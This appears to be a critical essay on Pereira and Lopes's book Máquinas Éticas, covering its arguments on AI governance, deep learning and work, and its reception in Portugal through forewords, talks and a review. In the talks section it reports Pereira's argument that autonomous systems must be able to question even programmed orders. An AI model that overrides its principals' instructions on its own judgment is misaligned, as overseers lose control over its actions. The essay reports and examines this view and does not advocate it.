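In chapter 18, Pereira and Lopes find it odd that people who gave up God to be free now want to build a superintelligence and obey it. In 2020 they thought such a machine was still a long way off. Their main example is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A Go player has about 200 possible moves per turn, compared with about 20 in chess, so the program could not examine every possibility and learned by playing against itself. However, morality and politics lack the fixed rules and clear winner that Go has.

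They illustrate this with a car that must hit either an old person or a child, and say that hitting the old person would be acceptable in England and hitting the child in Japan. They cite no survey, and the contrast is probably oversimplified. The general point is still sound, because making a machine more intelligent would not settle a disagreement about what it should achieve.

The authors are more worried about who controls the AI that already exists. Private companies do much of the research, and they may neglect safety in the rush to sell their products first. The authors argue that governments cannot leave the checks to the companies, and give the example of the American aviation authority, which let Boeing carry out quality checks on its own 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed.

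Chapter 19 proposes that international bodies reward companies that cooperate on safety and punish those that do not, for example by excluding them from a shared pool of research. University teams would monitor the results. Portugal would also have a national AI ethics commission, which, according to chapter 1, should be independent of the government and answer to the president of parliament.

*Máquinas Éticas* makes the alarming suggestion that companies could organise cyberattacks against teams that refuse to share their knowledge. This would give companies an excuse to attack rivals, and a team might have a good reason for secrecy, such as having discovered something dangerous. Relying on universities is more sensible, but the book acknowledges that they have also come under pressure to serve industry.

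### How do the warnings look in late 2026?

Pereira and Lopes thought the AI of their time was oversold. They called deep-learning programs "quite simple and limited" because the programs found patterns in data but could not work out what would happen if something changed. Their example is software that helps American judges decide whether to release prisoners on parole by comparing a prisoner's age, ethnicity, religion and other characteristics with past cases. Each decision becomes part of the record, so the software can keep reinforcing old patterns.

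That description does not fit the leading systems of late 2026. Large language models are also a product of deep learning, but they can discuss hypothetical cases, write software and prove new mathematical theorems. The authors wrote that "serious AI" was still to come, but they did not expect deep learning to be enough to produce it. Only some of their warnings depend on AI being simple.

| Warning | Does it depend on AI being simple? |
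|---|---|
| Programs that cannot give reasons should not make decisions about people | Partly. Newer systems can give reasons, but these may not be how they reached the answer |
| Parole software treats people as statistics | Yes, but simple programs can remain in use after better ones exist |
| Owners will take most of the gains | No |
| Competition will make companies neglect safety | No, and mistakes can do more harm when systems are more capable |
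| Governments and companies will use AI to watch and influence people | No |

The warning about jobs does not depend on it either, because an employer may replace a worker with a worse machine if it is cheap enough. More capable AI greatly strengthens the first step of the argument, that machines are taking over mental work. It strengthens the third step less, because a machine's abilities do not show how many people will lose their jobs or what other work they will find. The book's forecasts are for 2030, so it is too early to judge them fully.

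## How was the book received in Portugal?

*Máquinas Éticas* seems to have had a quiet reception in Portugal. The public response found so far is mainly two forewords by people close to the project, a few talks by Pereira and some press interviews with him. No review in Portuguese has been found. The only full review found is *Pereira book review* (2020), written in English about the English edition by Jeffrey White, a philosopher in the Netherlands. Printed newspapers and school publications are often hard to find online, so the book may have had more attention than these sources suggest.

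### The two forewords

Neither of the book's two forewords is an independent assessment. In their acknowledgements, Pereira and Lopes thank Helena Barbas for revising the whole Portuguese manuscript, and João Caraça, a scientist who also writes about social questions, for a text he wrote during his first critical reading. Barbas was Pereira's master's student around 2002 and later worked with him on several projects. She calls her foreword "Homage" and says she has read almost everything Pereira has published.

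Barbas praises the book for its systematic treatment of problems that the law does not yet cover. Her main example is the self-driving car, because nobody has settled which road code it must obey or who is liable if it crashes. She also thinks the book is a practical guide to these problems for lay readers, who are already involved in them, knowingly or not. She cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's view that scientists should explain their work because the public pays for much of it and because discovery is exciting to share. She thinks Pereira and Lopes do justice to both reasons.

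Her remark about Lopes's "philosophical metaphors" is the only comment found, apart from the authors' own, on what he in particular brought to the book. She praises him, but only for making Pereira's thesis accessible, a smaller role than the one described in the preface.

Caraça recommends the book for its authors' lucidity and experience, and calls writing it an act of citizenship. Most of his foreword, though, argues that capitalism developed by separating parts of life that belong together. In his account, Machiavelli separated politics from ethics, and the Industrial Revolution separated the economy from ethics. Production then became separate from culture and, around the end of the twentieth century, from workers. Caraça asks whether machines that can fully replace workers will free people or dominate them.

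His answer comes from his father, the mathematician Bento de Jesus Caraça. In a note to a lecture printed in 1939, Bento Caraça responded to critics who blamed machines for unemployment, overproduction and turning human beings into automatons. He wrote that no people could now develop normally without machines, and that the evils lay in "the inequality of distribution of the benefits". He considered this a problem of social morality, which technicians could not solve for everyone else.

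This is good support for the book's call for a new social contract, but it fits less well with making machines moral. If the trouble always comes from a machine's owners, there is little reason to teach the machine right from wrong. João Caraça comes close to saying so when he dismisses superintelligence as contemporary mythology and tells readers to look for the person or group that made or owns each machine. But his father was writing about machines that could not choose between courses of action. Sharing the profits of a nursing-home robot fairly would not settle when it should hand out painkillers.

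Caraça also defends the book's use of the word "slavery". The French writer Thierry Gaudin prefers the "domestication" of some people by others, but Caraça thinks "slavery" is better because it immediately raises questions of dignity and rights. That is a good reason to use the word about people, though it makes the book's idea of contented machine slaves harder to accept.

### Talks and interviews

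Pereira did almost all the public speaking that has left a trace.

| Date | Occasion | Is the book mentioned? | Is Lopes mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2020 | Interview with Pereira on TVI24, a news channel | Not in the notice | Not in the notice |
| 25 March 2021 | Pereira's webinar for Universidade Portucalense, Porto | Yes | Not in the notices |
| 16 April 2021 | Pereira's talk to Lions Clube de Guimarães | Yes | Yes, on the slides |
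| 27 October 2021 | Presentation of the book at the rectorate of Universidade Nova | Yes | Yes |
| January 2022 | Article in *Notícias Magazine* using an interview with Pereira | Unknown | Unknown |

The Portucalense webinar was titled "Máquinas Éticas", but the university's announcement, which Pereira forwarded to APPIA's members, introduces only Pereira. Three weeks later he spoke to the Lions club in Guimarães. In *Da Máquina Moral à Maquinaria da Moral*, Pereira (2021) invited anyone interested to join on Zoom. The recordings of both talks are in Portuguese and last about two hours each.

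Pereira used nearly the same abstract for both talks, and it begins almost exactly like the abstract for Pereira's 2019 lecture in Loulé. The 2021 audiences therefore probably heard an updated version of that lecture, with the book as further reading. The talks are weak evidence of interest in the book, since the organisers may just have wanted to hear Pereira.

On his slides for Guimarães, Pereira describes the book once as co-authored and once as "my recent 2020 book". He thanks Lopes at the end, in a list of six co-authors. He repeats much of the book's social argument, including the tax on software that replaces workers. He changes the caste society slightly by giving people who train machines their own caste, below the owners and managers. He also argues that autonomous systems must be able to question their orders, even programmed ones, because "just following orders" was not an acceptable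 answer at Nuremberg.

In an appendix to the slides, Pereira offers a way around the book's difficulty with determinism and blame. He writes that blame gives offenders reasons not to repeat what they did. It can regulate a robot that takes past blame into account when choosing what to do, and "metaphysical free-will is not needed." This is a sensible account of what blame is for, but it doesn't show that the robot would deserve the blame. People can train a dog by scolding it without thinking that the dog has done anything morally wrong.

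The same appendix proposes that robots should earn enough trust to monitor and enforce a community's norms, and that they should declare an obligation to report violations. Pereira seems to have in mind the ordinary ways people enforce norms among themselves, such as reminders and warnings. But a robot that reports its owner could also be very useful to the technological dictatorships feared in the book. The slides do not specify who would receive the reports.

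The October 2021 presentation is the only event found that was announced under both authors' names. Pereira's *Convite para a apresentação do livro "Máquinas Éticas"* (2021) lists them in its heading, with Lopes as "António Lopes". The invitation itself was an attached file, which has not been found. No account of the event has been found either, so it is unclear who spoke. There is also no record of a talk by Lopes alone, though he may well have given one at his school or in a local library without anybody recording it online.

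The university's science and technology library also promoted the English edition, Pereira and Lopes's *Machine Ethics*, in a series called "um livro na vitrine" ("a book in the display case"). The library's summary described it as the first systematic guide to machine ethics. That claim is hard to accept, because Pereira and Lopes did not want to write a comprehensive monograph, and their own reading list includes a chapter that Pereira co-wrote for a 2011 Cambridge University Press volume also called *Machine Ethics*.

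The press was interested in Pereira before the Portuguese book had a public presentation. *Entre/Tantos entrevista Luís Moniz Pereira, 1 de Março às 14:30h na TVI24* (Pereira, 2020) announced a 25-minute television interview, which came about five weeks after the English edition's release. The notice doesn't mention the book or Lopes, but Pereira may have talked about either on air.

Pereira (2022), in *colaboração imprensa Notícias Magazine*, wrote that the journalist had used only a small part of his written interview on the morality of AI systems in the magazine article, so he posted the whole text. The file's name suggests that the interview dates from October 2021, the month of the presentation. It is unknown whether the published article or *Ensino Magazine*'s June 2023 coverage mentions the book or Lopes.

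In 2023 Pereira also supported a six-month pause on advanced AI. This was his own view, and no statement by Lopes about it has turned up. In the first chapter of their book, he and Lopes ask whether Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, who warned scientists to stop or slow down, are the Prometheus figures of our time. Even if the comparison expresses admiration for their foresight, it does not show whether Lopes would have supported this particular pause.

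### A review from outside Portugal

White was an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of Twente and a visiting researcher in Okinawa when he reviewed *Machine Ethics* for *Prometheus*, a journal about innovation. He liked the book. He found it much less technical than Pereira's earlier work and better suited to readers interested in philosophy. He was surprised by how little it covers the computer programs it is based on. Much of his review covers the forewords and opening chapters, partly because he did not want to spoil the ending.

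White most values the idea that computer models could help people see where their choices are leading. He compares AI to a telescope because it could show what would happen if a society adopted a given rule. This matters to him because some of the necessary changes may take many generations. He is also more hopeful than the authors, and ends by suggesting that the problem may have fairly simple solutions.

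As an example of how the models could help governments, White quotes the book's threshold for compensation when somebody breaks an agreement, which is the one the book sets too high. Few reviewers would check a number like this against the original paper, but the error means that White's praise is not independent support for the science.

He is also gentle with the argument about free will, raising the objection from determinism and quoting the authors' answer without saying whether he finds it convincing.

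White's main objection is about religion. The book treats religious rules as memes that once helped groups but can outlive their usefulness. White accepts that many have, but says the authors miss an important point, that "religions themselves are technologies". Citing Kant, he describes religion as a device that people invented to promote morality by directing the members of a community towards the same good from birth to death. It has used guilt, shame and apology to do so. If guilt is still useful but the old institutions no longer work, people have to work out how to build new ones. White also wonders whether people have been using their religions incorrectly.

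The objection is only partly fair. By White's own account, the book says that groups kept religious rules because they helped the groups coordinate, which is close to treating religion as a technology. White makes a better, practical point about the proposal by Pereira and Lopes to give machines guilt and people a new social contract. A contract about work and taxes would not give people the shared story that a religion provides. White recommends returning to Plato's *Republic*, which discusses the stories and songs that a good city should pass on, and he reads the book by Pereira and Lopes as a challenge to remake inherited myths.

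His own proposal also has a problem, because religious guilt may depend on people believing that the religion is true. Someone who saw a religion as a device designed by a committee to improve cooperation might feel no guilt about ignoring it. Pereira's models avoid this problem because their agents simply follow the rule for guilt, but people would need a reason to follow it. It is not known whether Pereira or Lopes replied to the review.

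White probably knew Pereira. The preface to *Machine Ethics* lists two chapters that Pereira co-wrote for *Rethinking Machine Ethics in the Age of Ubiquitous Technology*, a 2015 volume edited by J. White and R. Searl. The reviewer has the same name and subject as the editor and calls Pereira "Luis" throughout the review, though the review does not mention the volume. White writes "Luis and Antonio" when discussing the book's views on society and "Luis and colleagues" when discussing the research, and does not attribute any idea to Lopes alone.

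### Who cites it in Portuguese?

Pereira is the only author found to have cited *Máquinas Éticas* in a Portuguese-language work. His 2020 essay on the machinery of morality cites the book in a footnote. According to NOVA LINCS, the essay appeared in a collection about Portuguese science policy, which the Centro Nacional de Cultura launched on Portugal's National Day of Scientific Culture. The essay may therefore have reached people involved in government. *Inteligência Artificial Ética na Administração Pública* (Pereira, 2023), a paper on the ethical use of AI in public administration, also ends with a reference to the book.

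Other Portuguese writing on AI policy quotes Pereira, for instance his definition of AI as a scientific discipline that uses computers' capacity to process symbols. But the definition is credited to him alone, and he had been writing about AI for decades, so the quotation is not evidence that anyone was reading *Máquinas Éticas*. The more than 8,000 citations that White found for Pereira on Google Scholar in 2020 are not evidence of this either, because they cover his whole career and nearly all of them must be older than the book.
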